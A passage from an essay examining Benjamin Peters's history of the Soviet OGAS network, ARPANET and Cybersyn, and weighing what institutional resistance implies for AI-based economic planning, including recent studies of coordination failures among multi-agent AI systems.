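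Yee, who blames the failure of OGAS on its size, objects that ARPANET was a small project built with spare resources. It had only four sites in 1969. A university that shared its computer gave up some machine time, but a ministry that shared its production figures could lose its independence. Perhaps the Americans cooperated because they had so little to lose. Peters's comparison cannot separate the effect of good institutions from that of a modest project. A fairer Soviet counterpart would have been a network joining a few research institutes.

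Cybersyn helps a little with this problem, since it had a similar purpose to OGAS but a different scale. Its Cyberstride software produced its first printout in March 1972, less than five months after Beer arrived. That makes Yee's point about size look stronger, though Cybersyn also had the advantage of a single sponsor.

Gottlieb doubts that these projects are comparable to the internet. He calls Cybersyn "no prototypical Internet", because a network that runs a nation's production has to be secure and can show most of its data only to a few people. He thinks nothing like today's online culture would have grown out of it. He also argues that the Soviet Union had no civilian sphere independent of the state in which such a network could have developed, so he considers Peters's question moot.

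Gottlieb is right about Cybersyn and probably about OGAS, which Glushkov designed for planners and managers. But his objection applies mostly to the phrase "Soviet internet". Peters can still ask why one government built a national computer network and another did not, even if the two networks would have served different purposes. The lack of a civilian sphere is also an institutional explanation.

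A defender of capitalism might say that Peters gives the state too much credit. The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, but a private consulting company, Bolt Beranek and Newman, held the initial contract, and private business later helped bring the internet to the public. A Soviet engineer whose ministry turned him down had no such company to approach. On this view, the Americans could cooperate because firms and universities were free to make their own agreements, not because they had borrowed cooperation from socialism.

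Gottlieb criticizes the proposition from a socialist position. He thinks Peters reduces capitalism to individualism and socialism to altruism. He argues that companies have always profited from public investment, so capitalists who build on it are behaving like capitalists. He also says that hostile powers never gave socialist countries time to work out their contradictions. This last point is strong for Chile, where the United States cut off credit and financed the opposition, but much weaker for OGAS, which Soviet ministries defeated without foreign involvement.

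Peters answers both camps that the opposition of market and state describes neither case. He told Gershon that his book's most important dilemmas do not fall along that line, and that the political philosopher Hannah Arendt had nudged his conclusion beyond "tired cold war triumphalism" about markets and liberty. In a passage Gottlieb quotes, he writes that both systems needed to restrain self-interested competition. The facts support him, since a ministry that hoards its data is pursuing a private interest despite being a public body, and a private contractor did much of the work on ARPANET, a public project.

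However, the reply weakens his slogan. "The capitalists behaved like socialists" makes sense only to a reader who equates capitalism with competition and socialism with cooperation, and Peters wants to break that habit of thought. The line works as a joke about cold-war stereotypes, but it explains less than his plainer claim that ARPANET's builders cooperated and the Soviet ministries did not.

### "A Network Is Not a Network"

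Peters returned to the three projects in "A Network Is Not a Network", his chapter in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, edited by Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021). He argues that the history of any network begins with the wider world around it, and that networks develop by becoming part of existing hierarchies of power. Loeb explains in *Burn It All*, a review of the volume, that Peters compares ARPANET with OGAS and Cybersyn to make this case. Peters is arguing against the popular belief that networks let people get around the powerful.

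A dialogue between Peters and the Chinese internet scholar Yong Hu, published two years earlier in *Computer Network Histories* (Bory, Negro and Balbi, 2019), helps explain the title. In it, Peters says that people should not mistake a network for its design, just as reading a map is not the same as hiking the trail. The design shows which points connect, but the network also includes the organisations that pay for it, run it and decide who may use it. He says that engineers know what makes networks work, but historians may be better able to explain why they don't.

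The distributed network is his main example of a design that went wrong. He asks Hu how a technology that promised "global democracy and liberty" ended up "enchaining the world in surveillance". ARPANET's successors kept the open layout, in which no centre controls the traffic, but companies and governments used them to collect enormous amounts of personal information.

Peters poses this as a question for historians and does not answer it in the dialogue. Part of the answer may be that packet switching determines how data travel but not who stores them when they arrive, so a message can cross a network with no centre and still end up in one company's database.

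The ARPANET's history provides evidence about networks in use that OGAS could not, and it supports Peters's view that an open design does not guarantee a free network. Design still matters, because strong encryption in the early network would have made it harder for companies and governments to read what people sent. Calling what happened a "betrayal" of the design would also be too strong, since the Defense Department had paid for a way to share computers, not for a tool of democracy.

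## What Peters's argument implies for government and planning by AI

### People using statistical tools

Peters has published little on planning by AI. His fullest statement on AI is *Alt.AI*, an April 2024 keynote to an audience of Mormon transhumanists, who hope to extend human abilities through technology. In it he defines AI as "people using statistical tools", and complains that the tools now come with a crude philosophy about surpassing humanity and a great deal of salesmanship. Soviet history interests him partly because Soviet mathematicians worked on the same kinds of tools without a technology market. He thinks their record can help separate the features of the tools from the effects of capitalism.

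Two of Peters's examples bear on planning. In 1905 Andrei Markov described chains of events in which the chance of each next step depends only on the present state. In 1933 Andrei Kolmogorov gave probability a general mathematical foundation. Peters concludes that the methods behind machine learning have always described many possible futures, but a planner has to commit to one. If a factory makes 100 units in four years out of five and 60 in the fifth, its average is 92, and a plan that counts on 92 will be wrong every year. Statistics can supply the odds of a bad year, but someone still has to decide how much to hold in reserve for it.

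Peters also presents seventy years of Soviet "statistical governance" as a trial already run. It ended with Chernobyl and a collapsed economy, and he wonders whether the Soviet Union went through a kind of AI apocalypse first. The connection has some basis, since Kirtchik, in *The Soviet scientific programme on AI*, places the Academy of Sciences' AI research of the 1970s and 1980s within a larger movement to rationalise Soviet government. But the Soviet state never ran its economy by AI, or even by the network Glushkov wanted, so its collapse gives much less reason to expect AI planning to fail than to distrust a government that believes its own figures.

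He is more careful when he compares large technology companies with late Soviet planners. He says both are led by powerful people committed to long-term planning and "population-wide surveillance", but adds that there are "way more differences than there are similarities". He does not list the differences, but two seem important for planning. A company can use market prices to value its supplies, and its chief executive can usually dismiss a manager who hides stock. Kosygin had no such prices and could not easily make one ministry show its accounts to another.

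In a 2019 conversation with Gutfrański, Peters pointed out that Google and Amazon run warehouses, supply chains and coal-powered data centres, so they are industrial powers as much as Soviet ministries were, even if their users see only a phone. He was less specific when Gutfrański later asked what the Soviet experience could teach about the power of technology companies. He agreed that their power was a problem and then told a joke about the first ARPANET message. He also said that entrepreneurs should learn from OGAS to put less trust in technocratic solutions and pay more attention to institutions and "cultures of trust".

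### Private domination

Peters's worry about data applies to states as well as companies. At the end of *How Not to Network a Nation*, he warns of "logics of private domination", and when Hutchings asked about the phrase, he applied it to "information-omnivorous corporations and states". A state security service is a public body, but its power is private in the sense that it can gather records on people who have no way to see them, correct them or refuse their collection. The power of the ministries that kept their production figures from Glushkov was private in the same sense.

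Peters told Hutchings that current debates about privacy "cannot help but misunderstand the problem", but he left the explanation for another time. One plausible reason is that these debates treat privacy as a person's ability to keep a fact secret. AI weakens that protection because a model can predict the fact from the records of similar people. A bank and a tax office may both treat someone as likely to be ill even if that person has never told them about an illness. Whether the bank or the tax office owns the model makes little difference to that person.

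Hutchings asked Peters whether his research had led him to recommend any particular model for limiting private domination, and Peters said he did not know the answer.

Peters may say more in later work. His curriculum vitae, updated in March 2025, lists two books on AI in development, *AI Media Theory* and *The Computer is Not a Brain*, the second a Soviet prehistory of the field. It also lists "How Not to Talk about (the Philosophy of) AI", a chapter he had submitted to *Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Pantsar, Stjernfelt and Gramelsberger (2025). That collection has since come out, but the bookseller's incomplete list of chapters does not include his. On Bluesky, where his posts run to November 2025, Peters still described himself as "writing on (post-)Soviet AI" and had announced neither book.

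### Computing the plan

A government that wanted to plan an economy with AI would face three obstacles: computing the plan, obtaining true data for it, and getting institutions to give up some of their authority to it. Peters says least about computing the plan. Glushkov estimated that managing the Soviet economy required about 10¹⁶ operations a year. The fastest supercomputers now do more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they could do a year of that work in about a hundredth of a second.

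The mathematics has also advanced. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-made algorithm that solves linear programming, the method for making the best use of limited resources, in strongly polynomial time. The researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls finding such an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation. For a plan with *n* unknowns and *m* limits, the number of arithmetic steps it needs is at most a fixed polynomial in *n* and *m*, however many digits the figures have. Earlier methods with a comparable guarantee could need more steps when the figures had more digits. With the new algorithm, the bound is the same whether a workshop has 150 kilograms of steel or 150.372918.

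This is a major theoretical advance, but planners may hardly notice it. The usual way to solve such problems is the simplex method. Huiberts's *Analyzing the simplex method by-the-book* (2026), a talk she gave in March, starts from the fact that the method runs much faster than theory can explain. Software could therefore solve large planning problems long before the new guarantee existed. The guarantee also covers only the calculation, so it doesn't prevent a manager from hiding steel or resolve disagreements between authorities about what to maximise.

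The result counts against some of Peters's own writing. In *10 Ways Not to Talk about Artificial Intelligence*, published in Wayfare in 2023, he played down language models' scores on law exams because the models had trained on public exam data. That suspicion was reasonable for exams, but training on existing answers cannot explain how a model solved an open problem, since nobody had an answer for it to train on.

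Peters also told readers to discount any analysis that assumes exponential growth, and to ask who profits from a prediction. Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review of eighteen months of AI forecasts, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, suggests that this advice would have misled them. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September. Superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, made some of the largest errors. The leaders of AI companies, who had the most to gain from optimism, were only slightly too optimistic.

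Progress in AI has made these doubts outdated. Peters can fairly reply that his main target was prediction over decades, which eighteen months of forecasts do not test, and that a company can profit from a true prediction. His argument about institutions holds up better, because it never depended on the machines being weak. He has always maintained that Soviet engineers were good enough to build the network. In the 2023 essay he even gives an institutional explanation for the success of neural networks, writing that Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory made its breakthroughs largely because the Canadian government kept funding the research while American and British funders chased other trends.

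### Obtaining true data

AI could do more about the second obstacle. In the earlier example, ten factories could each make 100 units but reported 85, so a perfect optimiser planned for 850. Suppose the government now has sensors that measure capacity, but only one ministry, which runs four of the factories, agrees to install them. The optimiser would then plan for 4 × 100 + 6 × 85 = 910 units. The sensors would reveal 60 of the 150 missing units, but better sensors would not reveal the other 90, because the government may not install any in the remaining six factories.

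Even 910 may overstate the benefit of the sensors, because the ministries most willing to accept them are likely to be those with the least to hide. If the managers of these four factories had already been reporting 100, the plan would have stood at 910 without any sensors, and the government would have gained nothing by buying them.

A good AI system might not need the other ministries' permission. It could estimate the capacity of the remaining six factories from the machines they had bought and their output in their busiest weeks. If it estimated each at 97, the plan would rise to 982, close to the true total of 1,000. This is an advantage over anything Glushkov had, and it reduces the power of a manager who lies. But the system would need records from whoever sold the machines, so it could work around one ministry that withheld data only if others shared theirs.

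Estimates will also sometimes be wrong. A factory with a cracked press may be able to make only 90, so its manager will lose a bonus for missing a target of 97. The manager will appeal, and somebody will have to decide whether to accept the manager's figure or the model's. Managers whose presses work properly will make the same appeal. By then the dispute will have shifted from measurement to who makes the final decision.

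### Getting institutions to yield

Peters's history is about the third obstacle, and the political scientist Henry Farrell offers a useful way to think about it. In *AI as Governance*, he compares AI with markets, bureaucracy and democracy, which all make complicated human relations manageable but lose some information in the process. He suggests that political scientists can study AI as a technology that these older systems use, or as a separate form of governance with its own ways of representing and coordinating people.

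Soviet ministries took computers for their own use but resisted a network that might have coordinated them from outside. If Peters is right about why, a present-day government should find it easy to give each department an AI system that drafts its reports and forecasts its spending, but should expect much more trouble with a system that moves money between departments. A department loses nothing by accepting the first system, and may even become better at defending its budget.

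The economist Maximilian Kasy ends *The Means of Prediction* with a chapter on bringing the means of prediction, a phrase that echoes Marx's "means of production", under democratic control. Peters describes private domination but offers no answer to it, and Kasy's proposal about who should command AI could serve as one. Peters's history suggests a practical test for the proposal. Any such plan takes data and discretion away from particular companies and agencies, so its supporters need to know why those organizations would agree or how a government could make them. A public benefit may not be enough, since the finance minister opposed OGAS even though Glushkov promised that it would bring the state five times its cost.

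### Could AI replace the officials?

The strongest objection to applying Peters's argument to AI is that AI might replace the people the argument is about. Garbuzov had a ministry to protect, and factory managers had bonuses to lose. Today's AI might be able to do their jobs, which Glushkov's computers never could, and it would not necessarily have such interests.

Peters would probably dispute the premise. In his keynote he responds to the saying that AI will not replace workers but someone using AI will, arguing that AI is already "people all the way down". In a 2018 chapter he also argues that talk about superintelligence centres on an analogy between computer and brain, which he thinks is false. This does not answer the objection, because an AI system need not resemble a brain to allocate steel, and if it can do an official's work, it hardly matters whether we call it a statistical tool.

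His definition is more useful as a reminder that somebody gives the system its instructions. A finance ministry could replace every clerk with an AI agent and still tell the agents to guard its budget. That would remove the clerks' private motives, but the agents would still serve the ministry's interest.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Lampinen and colleagues (2026) ran five leading models through 77 scenarios in which several users had to share something, such as a clinic's calendar or a computing budget. Either a single agent acted for all the users, or each user had a separate agent. The teams of separate agents produced worse results for the group in all four settings. When the agents could not communicate, the teams collapsed completely in two of the settings. Letting them communicate reduced the damage but did not eliminate it.

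Peters has not discussed these experiments, so the comparison with Soviet ministries is not his. The comparison is also loose, since managing a clinic's calendar is very different from planning a national economy. But the agents had no careers, pensions or old grudges, and acting for users with different goals was enough to cause trouble. A state in which each ministry had its own AI could end up as divided as the Soviet Union of the 1970s.

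The other half of the result gives defenders of AI planning some support, because the single agent did better than the teams. Some remedies also helped the teams, though their effects varied with the setting. They included naming a team lead, giving explicit procedures, and having the platform make each agent read the others' messages before committing itself. These are design choices, so they count against a strong reading of Peters's remark that design values cannot save anyone from institutional practices. But someone must have the power to impose such designs. The experimenters could decide that one agent would serve everyone, whereas Glushkov had to ask the ministries, and replacing their officials with AI would have needed the consent of much the same people.

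Conflicting interests do not explain every failure. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that all saw the same record and chose between two options. Groups running on a model called Sol averaged 6.00 completed tasks. When each agent also received a different number, the average rose to 7.25, but when all nine received the same number, it fell to 5.12. Similar agents with identical information seem to crowd into the same choice, and different numbers seem to help them spread out. Different numbers did not help every model, since agents running on Haiku chose the same option whatever number they received. A planner who replaced quarrelling officials with copies of one model might therefore end the quarrels and still leave factories idle. That problem would be much easier to solve than Glushkov's, because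 nobody's authority would depend on leaving it unsolved.

So the objection succeeds where one organisation already has authority over everything it wants to plan. A company can put a single AI system in charge of its own warehouses, and a government can do the same with a pipeline. The objection would hold for a whole economy only if a government were strong enough to impose one system on every ministry and large firm, overcoming the kind of resistance that stopped OGAS. Whoever instructed the system would then hold the records of the entire economy, and no rival institution could refuse them anything. This would be private domination on a scale that rivalry between the Soviet ministries prevented.
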